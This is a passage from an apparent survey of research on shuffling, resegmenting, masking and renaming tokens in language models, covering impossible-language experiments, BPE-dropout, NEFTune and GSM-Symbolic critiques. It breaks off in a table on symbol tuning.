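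Readers can guess the word order of most ordinary sentences from the words alone. "Bookshelf", "cleans" and "he" fit together in only one sensible way. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) tested this by using a pretrained language model to search for the most likely order of a shuffled sentence. Shuffled inputs lowered scores on nearly all GLUE tasks, but after this reconstruction the drop was small or absent. Knowledge of facts seems to depend even less on order. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) reports only slight differences on word analogies between models trained on normal and shuffled text, but removing the position embeddings did substantial harm.

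Sinha and colleagues reply that a model can predict the most likely word order without encoding the actual one. A model that always predicts "the dog bit the man" over "the man bit the dog" will usually be right, so a test made up of typical sentences will not reveal that it ignores the actual order.

### Shuffled English as an impossible language

Linguists have also used shuffling to test whether language models learn languages no human could learn as easily as they learn real ones. Noam Chomsky and others have claimed that they do, and that the models therefore tell us nothing about human language. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by training GPT-2 small on altered versions of a 100-million-word English corpus meant to resemble what children hear and read. They cut the text into tokens before shuffling, so the pieces of a word did not stay together.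 The table uses their example, the bookshelf sentence, which has nine tokens including the full stop.

| Version | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Random shuffle | A new order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Deterministic shuffle | One fixed order for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
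| Local shuffle | One fixed order within every group of three | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Even-odd shuffle | Every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |

Perplexity was highest for the random shuffle, followed by the deterministic shuffles and then the local shuffles with groups of ten and five. The even-odd shuffle and the local shuffle with groups of three came closest to normal English, which had the lowest perplexity throughout training. Reversing all or part of each sentence made much less difference. Kallini and colleagues trained five models per version and got similar results without position embeddings.

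They suggest that GPT-2 learns most easily when tokens that help to predict each other are close together, as they usually are in real languages. This explains why larger groups were harder and why reversal, which keeps neighbours together, did little harm. It fits the even-odd shuffle less well, because perplexity there was among the lowest of all the shuffles even though "He" and "cleans" end up five places apart.

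A subtler change moved the marker for a verb's number and tense four tokens or four words to the right, so the model had to count to predict it. Overall perplexity was almost the same, but Kallini and colleagues found that the model predicted the marker best when it directly followed the verb. The model still learned the counting rules to some extent. The researchers also swapped internal vectors between sentences with singular and plural subjects, and found that information about the subject took much the same route through the network under all three placement rules.

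### Harder to learn or harder to predict?

Higher perplexity does not always mean that a language is harder to learn, because shuffling can make the text itself less predictable. Suppose a sentence has n different tokens and we put them in a random order. The entropy of a text, the average number of bits that even a perfect model needs to encode it, then changes by

log₂(n!) − H(order | tokens)

Here H(order | tokens) is the uncertainty about the original order for someone who knows the tokens. If the nine tokens of the bookshelf sentence allow only one sensible order, this term is zero and the random shuffle adds log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits. This is 2.05 bits per token, which makes the best possible perplexity about four times as high. The random shuffle's last place in the ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-2 learns.

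The objection does not apply to the other shuffles. A deterministic shuffle turns each sentence into exactly one other sentence, and the process can be reversed. A perfect model could assign each shuffled sentence the probability of its original:

p_shuffled(s) = p_English(unshuffle(s))

An ideal model would have the same perplexity on deterministically shuffled text as on normal English. This also holds for the local and even-odd shuffles and for reversal, provided that the comparison text contains the same extra markers. If GPT-2 has a higher perplexity on these versions, the difference must come from the model or its training. Each model trained on one deterministic shuffle also predicted that shuffle better than the others did, so it had learned something about the particular rule as well as which tokens occur together.

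Part of the difficulty may still have little to do with grammar. The order in a deterministic shuffle depends on sentence length. A left-to-right model has no access to that length until the sentence ends, so its predictions have to account for many possible lengths at once.

### Other languages, conflicting results

Two studies from 2025 extended the comparison beyond English and came to different conclusions. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2 small on the same sentences in 12 languages from four families, with about 10 million words in the English version. In 11 languages, the real language had a lower average perplexity than all its shuffled versions at every point measured. The exception was Italian, where swapping every pair of neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not statistically significant.

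Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained the same kind of model on Wikipedia text in nine languages, using 90 million tokens per language. Their alterations included deterministic shuffles, swapped pairs, reversals, exchanges of the first and third words, and a marker placed three tokens after each verb. In most cases, GPT-2 learned the altered language as easily as the original, and sometimes more easily.

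The most likely reason for the disagreement is again whether the text was cut into word pieces before or after shuffling. Kallini and colleagues and Yang and colleagues shuffled word pieces, so their models also had to learn from broken words. Ziv and colleagues split the text at spaces and shuffled whole words. If broken words cause much of the difficulty, the earlier results are weaker evidence about grammar than they seem. Shuffling the same texts by word piece and by whole word would test this.

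Yang and colleagues trained three models per version. Ziv and colleagues report about one hour per run and 81 hours in total for nine languages with nine versions each, which implies one run per version. Small differences in their results, in either direction, could therefore be due to chance. Several of their alterations are also mild, and Kallini and colleagues had already found only small effects for reversals and displaced markers.

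In both studies, perplexity did not separate real languages as a group from impossible ones. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, normal Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English shuffled in groups of three. A classifier that used perplexity to tell real languages from impossible ones reached an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Ziv and colleagues found that perplexity varied much more between languages than between the versions of one language.

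Yang and colleagues also rearranged noun phrases into orders that keep the phrase intact but occur in no known language, such as adjective, number, determiner, noun. Perplexity did not distinguish these from orders that do occur. Models did favour the real orders in a separate test of generalisation, so perplexity may miss some of a model's preferences.

### Undoing a known permutation

In a deterministic shuffle, the model has to discover the rule for itself. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, studied a task that looks easier, in which the input states exactly how the items have been rearranged. The input consists of a permutation matrix P, with a single 1 in every row and column, followed by the rearranged items Y_P. The model has to produce

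Y = P⁻¹Y_P

A transformer with a causal mask and only attention layers provably cannot restore every shuffled list to its original order, whatever its weights and however many layers it has. For every permutation that moves at least one item, there is some list that the model fails to restore.

Suppose the original list is "a b" and the input contains "b a". To restore the list in place, the vector at the first item's position must represent a. But a is in the second position, and the causal mask prevents the first position from receiving information from it. Extra layers don't help because the mask applies to all of them. The same problem occurs with every rearrangement, because restoring the list always requires moving at least one item to an earlier position.

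The proof assumes a simplified transformer with no feed-forward layers and a separate code for each position. Feed-forward layers would not get around the mask, since they process each position separately, but the theorem does not formally cover them. More importantly, the answer has to appear at positions that are already part of the input. Alur and colleagues show that two changes each make the task possible with just two layers:

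- without the causal mask, every position can receive information from every other;
- with the mask, the input can end with one blank "scratch" token per item, and the answer appears there.

Scratch tokens work, whatever their content, because they come after the whole input and can attend to all of it. The construction also needs a special first token whose embedding is all zeros. Both results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In an experiment on the simplified model, removing the mask raised accuracy from chance to nearly 100%.

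When a language model writes its answer after reading the input, every new token can attend to the entire scrambled sentence, much as a scratch token can. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that language models can unscramble a sentence. Alur and colleagues suggest that having extra tokens that can attend to the whole input may be one reason models reason better when they write intermediate steps, even if the steps carry no useful information. They did not test this on a language model.

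### Restoring order as a training task

BERT has no causal mask, so it can learn to restore order directly. In *On the utility of enhancing BERT syntactic bias with Token Reordering Pretraining*, El Mesbahi, Mahmud and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on a task about word order instead of its usual task of filling in masked words. They hid the position numbers of some tokens, and for each token the model had to point to the one that came next. If both copies of "the" in "the dog saw the cat" lost their positions, the model could not tell them apart, so the researchers also numbered repeated tokens.

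The table shows average scores on GLUE and on parsing in six data sets.

| Training task | GLUE | Parsing |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in masked words | 81.6 | 90.7 |
| Restore order, 30% of positions hidden | 78.2 | 90.2 |
| Restore order, 50% hidden | 79.4 | 90.4 |
| Restore order, all hidden | 72.6 | 70.5 |

Hiding every position made the task much less useful, above all for parsing. The model can use visible positions to work out the hidden ones, but when all are hidden it has to infer the order from the words alone. It also isn't trained to use position numbers, which it will need in later tasks. El Mesbahi and colleagues argue that an earlier attempt to train T5 by unscrambling text did poorly because it shuffled everything.

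The reordering task helped most when a later task depended on word order and had few examples. In the best version, the researchers added a graph network on top of BERT during pretraining and removed it afterwards. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, this model scored 3.1 points more than ordinary BERT after fine-tuning on 32 examples and 7.9 points more after 128. It did worse than ordinary BERT on most other GLUE tasks. Training on both tasks together avoided most of that loss, but the resulting model scored only 1.1 points more on CoLA when fine-tuned on the full data.

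## Random segmentation, token replacement and embedding noise

Renaming every symbol or shuffling every sentence removes a cue almost completely. Researchers who mainly want a more accurate or more robust model usually randomise much less. They split some words in unusual places, hide or replace a few tokens, or add a little noise to the embeddings. These changes make a cue less reliable during training, and researchers usually turn them off when they use the trained model.

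### Cutting one word in several ways

Most language models cut text into tokens with byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE builds its vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, which produces a ranked list of merges. The tokeniser then splits each new word into characters and applies the highest-ranked merge available until none is left. For "unrelated", it might first build "re", "at", "ed" and "un", then "ated", "rel" and "related", and finally the whole word.

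The same word always gets the same tokens, so a model that receives "unrelated" as a single token has no direct evidence that it contains "related". Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, make the procedure random during training:

1. Split the word into characters.
2. Find all the merges that are possible at this point.
3. Drop each of them with probability p.
4. Apply the highest-ranked merge that remains and go back to step 2. If none remains, stop.

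BPE-dropout skips each merge with probability p, usually 0.1. With p = 0 it is ordinary BPE, and with p = 1 it leaves single characters. If "unrelated" has reached "un / related", only one merge is possible, so at p = 0.1 the word stays in two pieces 10% of the time. Other draws give "un / relat / ed" or "u / n / relate / d". The text is about 25% longer in tokens during training, but the finished model uses ordinary BPE.

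BPE-dropout weakens the fixed link between a word and its token but keeps the characters and their order the same. In 12 translation tests, it raised BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation, by 0.5 to 2.4 points over ordinary BPE. The gains were smaller with more training data. With 16 million English–French sentence pairs, using it on the English side alone added 0.45 points, but using it on both sides lowered the score by 0.71 points.

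The benefit was larger when the input contained misspellings, which the models had not trained on. Provilkov and colleagues altered each word with a probability of 10% by removing, inserting or replacing one character. The table shows BLEU scores on the original and misspelled text.

| Translation model | Ordinary BPE | BPE-dropout | Reduction in the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 27.41 → 24.45 | 28.01 → 26.03 | 33% |
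| German to English | 32.69 → 29.71 | 34.19 → 32.03 | 28% |
| English to French, 4 million pairs | 33.38 → 30.30 | 33.85 → 32.13 | 44% |
| English to French, 16 million pairs | 34.37 → 31.23 | 34.82 → 32.94 | 40% |

A misspelled word usually breaks into smaller tokens. Under ordinary BPE, common strings mostly occur inside longer tokens, so the model is rarely trained on them as separate tokens. BPE-dropout trains the model on them separately more often. It also changed the embeddings so that rare tokens were no longer separated from the others, and a token's nearest neighbours more often shared letters with it.

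Hiraoka's *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) adapted the idea to WordPiece, BERT's tokeniser. WordPiece takes the longest vocabulary item that matches the text, and MaxMatch-Dropout forces shorter matches by randomly ignoring some items. It also improved BERT's performance.

### Learning which letters a word contains

Ordinary tokenisation hides spelling. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, "book" is number 3092 and "cook" is number 171691, and these numbers don't show that the words share three letters. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) uses random segmentation to expose spelling. The program tokenises the text normally, then repeatedly picks a token at random and replaces it with two shorter vocabulary items that spell the same string, so "example" might become "exam / ple". By default, it attempts one split for every ten tokens.

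The researchers pretrained models of 50 million parameters and then fine-tuned them, with ordinary tokenisation, on questions about letters, such as which of "reason", "step", "continent" and "their" contains the most n's. The model pretrained with StochasTok soon answered almost all of them correctly, while models pretrained with ordinary BPE or BPE-dropout did much worse. It is unclear why BPE-dropout, which also shows a model the parts of words, helped so much less. StochasTok did not lower scores on standard language tests.

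The model was fine-tuned to find words containing a given string that was at most half as long as the word. It remained almost perfect with longer strings, so it had not simply memorised short beginnings and endings.

StochasTok adds no tokens to the vocabulary, so it can also improve a model that is already pretrained. After 30,000 steps of ordinary pretraining, another 2,000 steps with random splits were enough for the small model to learn the letter tasks almost perfectly. GPT-2 improved after 7,000 such steps, but the same number of extra steps with ordinary tokenisation had no effect.

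In another test, Sims and colleagues trained models to add long numbers and varied how they segmented the questions. A model trained on single characters was almost perfect when the questions were split into single characters, but scored close to zero with any other segmentation. The StochasTok model was almost perfect with its own segmentation and with ordinary BPE, BPE-dropout and single characters. Its training data had included both individual digits and longer groups of digits, so it was generalising to new combinations of familiar tokens.

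### Models trained on only one segmentation

Some large models can handle unusual segmentations without any such training. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, split the prompts of already trained models into token sequences that the standard tokeniser never produces, without changing the text.

Researchers measured how well OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, predicted Wikipedia passages with ordinary tokens, first without any context and then after a copy of each passage that had been split into tokens at random. The prompt stated that the two texts were identical. The copy reduced the average loss from about 2.5 nats per token to 0.06, equivalent to a fall in perplexity from about 12 to 1.06. To use the copy, the model had to recognise, for instance, that "prob / able" matches the single token "probable". This ability grew gradually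 during pretraining.

The model's internal vectors also became less sensitive to segmentation. For programming prompts, changing the segmentation shifted the last token's vector less and less in most layers during pretraining. The shift grew only in the final layer, which differs from the one before it by a single rescaling step, so part of this growth may reflect scale alone.

Jain, Day and Can also tested problem solving, which is harder than recognising a passage. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, and re-cut each token in the task with a probability between 0.2 and 1. The more tokens they re-cut, the more often OLMo-2 failed. Better models generally lost less performance, but the loss varied between model families. It was very small for Qwen3-8B and considerably larger for Gemma and Pythia models. Within OLMo-2, the largest improvement came with supervised fine-tuning,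 which also improved results on normally cut prompts.

The main comparison in this experiment changes both the segmentation and the method of generating answers, so it does not measure the effect of segmentation alone. For normal prompts, the researchers drew several answers at random from the model's probabilities. For re-cut prompts, they always took the most probable next token, so the answers varied only because the segmentation did. The rise in failures with the share of re-cut tokens is better evidence of segmentation's effect, because the method of generating answers stayed the same.

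Typos did less harm than re-segmenting the text. Jain, Day and Can suggest that typos help the model find more varied solutions because they change the wording as well as the tokens. But they inserted typos only into the written description of each task and left the surrounding code intact. They also changed just one character per affected token, while re-segmenting could break a token into many pieces. Typos may have done less harm simply because they kept more of the prompt familiar.

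### Masked and replaced tokens

Masking weakens identity more directly, since it hides some tokens and leaves the model to work from the rest. BERT's pretraining combines it with random replacement. The training program selects 15% of the tokens, and the model has to predict the original token at each selected position. If it selects "dog" in "the dog saw the cat", the input becomes:

- "the ___ saw the cat" with probability 80%
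- "the piano saw the cat", or some other random word, with probability 10%
- "the dog saw the cat" with probability 10%

BERT's developers chose this mixture because the mask symbol does not occur in later tasks. If the program masked every selected token, the model would never make predictions at ordinary words, so training would do less to make its vectors for them useful. Random replacement means any visible word might be wrong. At selected positions without a mask, the visible word is right about half the time, so the model has to compare it with its context. Only 1.5% of all tokens are replaced with random ones, so the context remains mostly reliable.

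Unlike consistent renaming, token replacement treats each occurrence independently. If "dog" appears twice, the program may replace one and leave the other, which also damages the pattern of repetition. As in Huang and colleagues' partial renaming, a model can detect the change only from context.

Masking can also act as a regulariser, reducing overfitting when a model learns a specific task. Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025), in *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, tested this on text that mixes two languages. The models had to identify the language of each word in Spanish–English text, do the same for Nepali–English text without any training on it, and judge the sentiment of Spanish–English sentences. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, without masking and with 10% of the tokens masked in training.

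| Model | Language, Spanish–English | Language, Nepali–English | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 96.92 → 97.06 | 73.85 → 75.85 | 51.04 → 52.73 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.56 → 93.93 | 81.86 → 81.88 | 49.18 → 53.99 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 94.97 → 95.17 | 80.24 → 82.39 | 51.97 → 53.17 |

All nine scores rose, by an average of 1.4 points, but more than a third of the total gain comes from one sentiment score. Xu and colleagues give one score per setting and don't report how much repeated runs vary, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. Masking half the tokens lowered all three language identification scores on familiar language pairs and two of the three sentiment scores.

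They argue that masking averages the gradient over many versions of the input, as if training an ensemble of models. The averaging follows directly from drawing the masks at random. Their derivation assumes that masked and unmasked inputs give roughly equal gradients on average, so it cannot explain why masking should help.

Part-of-speech tagging got steadily worse as the masking rate rose. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of labels (17). Another likely reason is that neighbouring words are usually in the same language but often have different parts of speech, so context is a much better guide to a masked word's language than to its part of speech.

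### Small noise on every embedding

Noise can also blur every token slightly instead of hiding a few. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added noise while fine-tuning language models to follow instructions. For the embedding x of each token, the model receives

x′ = x + (α / √(Ld)) · ε

Here L is the number of tokens in the sequence, d is the number of coordinates in each embedding, and α sets the strength of the noise. Each coordinate of ε is a new random number between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. Such a number has an average square of 1/3, so the noise over the whole sequence has an expected squared length of

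Ld · (α² / Ld) · (1/3) = α²/3

The total norm of the noise is about 0.58α for any sequence length, so each token gets less noise in a longer sequence. With α = 5 and 512 tokens, the noise on each token has a norm of about 0.13.

The noise that NEFTune adds to embeddings is too small to hide which token is which. The researchers added noise to 5,200 training examples and looked up the nearest vocabulary item for each noisy vector. The nearest item was always the original token up to α = 15, the highest value in their main experiments. NEFTune therefore perturbs the exact values of the embeddings but leaves token identity and structure recoverable.

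Its reported gains are nevertheless large. In the main test, AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the tested model's answer. For LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the Alpaca instructions, it rose from 29.79% to 64.69%. On three other sets of instructions it rose by 7.5 to 9.3 points.

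The noise also made the answers much longer. The average answer of the Alpaca model grew from 375 to 1,062 characters, and both people and language models tend to prefer longer answers. Jain, Chiang and colleagues tried to separate length from quality by making a standard model write more. They did this with the older LLaMA-1:

| Model and method | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
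| Standard fine-tuning | 32.36% | 375 |
| Standard, asked for a long and comprehensive answer | 48.01% | 621 |
| Standard, prevented from stopping early | 38.58% | 1,111 |
| NEFTune | 61.99% | 1,058 |

The model that could not stop early wrote slightly more than the NEFTune model and scored far lower, so length alone does not explain the result. But forcing a model to continue after it has finished is likely to produce filler. Asking for a long answer is a fairer control, and it recovered just over half the gain with answers still much shorter than NEFTune's. Neither control compares NEFTune with a standard model that naturally writes equally long answers.

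In a small human study, the researchers themselves compared 140 pairs of answers in random order. They preferred NEFTune in 88 cases and the standard model in 30, with 22 draws, a win rate of 74.6% excluding draws. GPT-4 gave NEFTune a win rate of 92.8% in the same kind of direct comparison. The smaller margin in the human study would fit GPT-4 favouring longer answers more than people do. AlpacaEval's developers later introduced a win rate that corrects for length, and rescoring the original answers with it would be a better test.

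Other results suggest that the noise changes the way a model answers more than the knowledge it draws on. Scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, stayed about the same. The NEFTune model fitted the Alpaca training answers less closely and had a slightly lower loss on a different set of instructions, as expected if it overfitted less. The Alpaca answers average only 270 characters, so overfitting to them could include learning to end answers early. Reduced overfitting may therefore partly explain the longer answers.

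The size of the gain also depends on the set-up. The researchers tried three noise levels for most models and kept the one that scored best on AlpacaEval with ChatGPT as judge, so the reported scores are somewhat optimistic. When they trained a small set of added weights on top of a compressed 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the best gain on Alpaca was under 5 points.

### Random values in vision transformers

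Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers*, multiplied the internal values of these tokens by random factors:

yₖ = A xₖ, with A = diag(a₁, …, a_d)

Here xₖ is the internal vector of patch k, and each factor aⱼ is a random number between 1 − Δ and 1 + Δ. Every layer and every new image gets a new draw, but within a layer all patches in an image share the same factors, so two patches with equal vectors still have equal vectors afterwards. Like consistent renaming, this changes the values but preserves many of the relations between tokens, though the change is much milder.

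The researchers wanted to make image classifiers more robust to adversarial inputs, which are images whose pixels an attacker has changed very slightly to cause an error. The standard attack repeatedly follows the gradient of the loss towards a wrong answer. The researchers combined the random factors (Δ = 1) with adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs when the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 2 on a scale of 255.

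| Test | Adversarial training alone | With random factors |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 71.61% | 73.83% |
| Standard attack | 42.33% | 49.32% |
| Attack that averages over the noise | 42.33% | 39.58% |

The random factors added 7 points against the standard attack. But they make each gradient noisy, so an attacker who uses only one draw may move the pixels in an unhelpful direction. The last attack averages the gradient over five draws at each step, and against it this gain became a loss of almost 3 points. Much of the apparent robustness had come from weakening the attack without making the classifier harder to fool. Popovic and colleagues point out that the stronger attack needs five times as much computation, but this is a small obstacle for a determined attacker.

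Gong, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Entangled Tokens for Adversarially Robust Vision Transformer*, instead added a random token to the image patches in each attention layer. At test time, their program draws one random token, computes a second that should affect the gradient differently, and picks one of the two at random. With 12 layers of 8 attention heads, this gives 2⁹⁶ possible combinations. They report better robustness on several image datasets. Having many combinations offers little protection by itself, because an attacker can estimate the average gradient from a small sample.

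### Robustness to which change?

These methods were evaluated with different scores, so we cannot rank them by the size of their gains. It is more useful to compare what each method varied in training with what changed in the test.

| Method | What varied in training | What changed in the test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE-dropout | Segmentation | Nothing | 0.5 to 2.4 BLEU points better |
| BPE-dropout | Segmentation | Spelling | 1.6 to 2.3 BLEU points better |
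| StochasTok | Segmentation | Segmentation, in addition problems | Almost perfect with all four tokenisers |
| Masking 10% of tokens | Which words are visible | One of the two languages | 0 to 2.2 F1 points better |
| NEFTune | Exact embedding values | Nothing | 7.5 to 34.9 points more wins, little change on multiple-choice tests |
| Random factors in vision | Scale of internal values | Pixels, standard attack | 7.0 points better |
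| Random factors in vision | Scale of internal values | Pixels, averaging attack | 2.8 points worse |

Training on varied segmentations gives the clearest gains in robustness, especially when the test also disrupts segmentation. It already exposes models to part of the effect of a misspelling, because the tokeniser splits misspelled words into unusual pieces. To separate the effect of unusual segmentation from that of wrong letters, researchers could test BPE-dropout models on misspellings that barely change the segmentation, such as a typo in a word already split into single letters. If the models' advantage disappeared, they would have learned to handle unusual splits but not wrong letters.

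Robustness to changes unlike the training noise needs separate evidence. Jain, Chiang and colleagues did not test whether NEFTune helps with typos or reworded instructions. It may not, because a typo usually replaces a token with quite different ones, whereas their noise never moved a token's vector closer to another token's vector than to its own original one.

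## Large pretrained models: renamed symbols at test time and arbitrary symbols in fine-tuning

Most evidence on renamed symbols comes from small models trained from scratch. Retraining a large language model on randomised input is expensive, so researchers have usually changed the test questions instead and measured how far accuracy falls. A few have changed the training too, by fine-tuning large models on arbitrary labels or training code models on programs with renamed variables.

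### Names, numbers and added clauses

GSM8K is a widely used collection of grade-school maths problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each. They tested 25 models, giving them eight worked examples before each question. One of their problems, slightly shortened, shows the kinds of changes they made.

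| Change | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? | 190 |
| Names | Maria picks 44 plums on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. | 190 |
| Numbers | Oliver picks 30 kiwis on Friday, 41 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. | 131 |
| Irrelevant clause | The original, but five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. | 190 |

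Only the change of names is a relabelling. New numbers require a new calculation, and an added clause gives the model more to interpret. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added conditions that change the answer. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $31, but a further price cut and a discount reduce this to $18. A lower score on such a problem may just mean that it is harder.

The table gives percentage accuracy for some of the models. The main variants change names and numbers together.

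| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models probably match patterns from their training data rather than reason formally. But changing only the names hurt scores the least. A model's score on the original questions was usually close to the middle of its scores on the renamed sets, while changing the numbers lowered scores and made them more variable.

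Some of the published figures also look wrong. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B score 61% and 74% on the original questions, but both score 74.6% on the variants. Two versions of Gemma-7B show the same pattern.

### How much of the drop is real

The comparison uses only 100 original questions. For a model that gets 87% of them right, the usual 95% margin of error is about ±6.6 percentage points, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that such margins are usually too narrow for small benchmarks. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they tested for significance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that both scores are uncertain. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under the test their critics prefer.

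That test has the opposite weakness, because it treats the two sets of questions as unrelated although every variant comes from one of the originals. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a statistical model that lets each template have its own difficulty. The performance of eight changed significantly. With a 5% threshold, we would expect about one by chance, so the drop is probably real for some models, though much less general than the original paper claimed.

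Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic could not explain the drop, since 98.3% of the calculations that Gemma2-9B-it wrote out for the variants were correct, compared with 98.9% for GSM8K. But if a solution takes four calculations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the model would answer 93.4% of the variants and 95.7% of the GSM8K questions correctly. That difference would account for 2.3 points of the model's 7.9-point drop.

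The wording of the worked examples also mattered. When Długosz and colleagues rewrote the examples in four formats, five of the eight models no longer showed a significant change in any format. A general inability to reason with new names and numbers should not depend so much on how the examples are phrased, though a non-significant result doesn't prove that the effect has gone.

Mirzadeh and colleagues base a better argument on the questions where only the names were changed. If a model understands a problem, changing the names should not affect whether it solves it. Gemma2-9B sometimes solved the original question but failed on a renamed copy. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the new names must have caused the failure.

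This shows that the output is sensitive to names, but not that the model relies on stored knowledge about them. Suppose a model can solve each hard question with half of all possible names. It will fail on half the renamed copies of questions it got right and succeed on half the copies of those it got wrong. To tell whether it depends on particular names, we need to know whether the changes go mostly in one direction.

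### From Linda to Bob

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested for such a direction in nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Many of their problems resemble a famous psychology question about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. It asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second option, although two things can never be more probable together than either is alone.

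The researchers gave each model pairs of problems that differed only in the chosen words. If a pairs were solved only before the change and b only after it, the test statistic is

z = (b − a) / √(a + b)

If names don't matter, a and b should be about equal and z close to zero. The z statistic helps separate a consistent bias from random sensitivity, but it doesn't measure the size of the bias. With 500 pairs, a = 40 and b = 15 give z = −3.4, which is very unlikely to arise by chance, yet accuracy has fallen by only 5 points.

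In one test, the prompt included the Linda problem with its solution as an example. Changing "Linda" to "Bob" in the example made all the models worse at solving other problems of the same kind. In another test, replacing a celebrity with an unknown person, such as Taylor Swift with "Lauren", made the models better, because associations with the celebrity no longer interfered with their answers. Stored associations with the names affected the answers in both tests, even though the logic of the problems stayed the same.

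A third test used a well-known puzzle about finding the fastest of 25 horses when only five can race at a time. GPT-4 and Claude did worse when the horses were replaced with other animals. But Jiang and colleagues' printed version asks first for the fastest three and later for the top five, so models that knew the classic version may have found it easier to work out which question to answer.

The remaining tests changed the problems in ways other than relabelling. Replacing "some" with "a subset of" tests whether the model recognises a synonym, and adding "Research from MIT supports the finding that" gives it a reason to trust a premise. Jiang and colleagues conclude that token bias accounts for most of the models' success on such problems. Their test can show that a bias exists, but not how much of a model's success comes from bias and how much from reasoning.

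### Newer models and irrelevant clauses

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, retested the largest effect in the original study, the drop in accuracy when a question includes an irrelevant clause. It covered GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant clauses, so the post used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy fell about as much as in 2024.

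GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 of the 945 passed. On these, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Many of the rejected clauses could reasonably affect the answer, such as a remark that three of a basketball player's shots had been reclassified from three points to two.

The version of GPT-4o that fell from 94.9% to 63.1% in the original study also showed no significant drop on the checked questions. The smaller effect therefore comes mainly from the choice of clauses, not from model improvements between 2024 and 2026.

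The check may have been too strict. It rejected a remark about how much a bag held last season but accepted one about unpaid leave in an earlier month, although both describe the past. A second model kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for the first, and the two often disagreed. If the checking model rejected clauses because they confused it, the remaining questions would be easy for similar models. With only 117 questions, a drop of a few points could go unnoticed. At least some of the original errors were genuine. When a question asked what Liam should pay "now" and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, o1-preview calculated last year's total.

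None of this isolates the effect of names, because the new questions all come from templates that change names and numbers together. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a names-only test of maths word problems on current reasoning models. The closest is Işık and Li's test of GPT-5.2 on logic problems, in which renaming the variables often changed the model's solution but rarely made it wrong.

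### Fine-tuning on arbitrary labels

Symbol tuning is meant to make models rely more on the prompt. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) replaced the labels in 22 text datasets with arbitrary symbols. In a prompt about film reviews, for instance, positive reviews might be labelled "foo" and negative ones "bar". The prompt contains no instructions, so the model has to work out the task from the examples. The symbols come from a set of about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters, and they change from prompt to prompt.

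The researchers fine-tuned Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models already trained to follow instructions, and tested it on 11 new tasks with symbols that had not occurred in symbol tuning. They also swapped the two labels in six of the tasks, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". The table shows percentage accuracy before and after symbol tuning.

| Model size (parameters) | Normal labels, with instructions | Arbitrary labels, with instructions | Arbitrary labels, no instructions | Swapped labels |
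|---|---|---|---|---|
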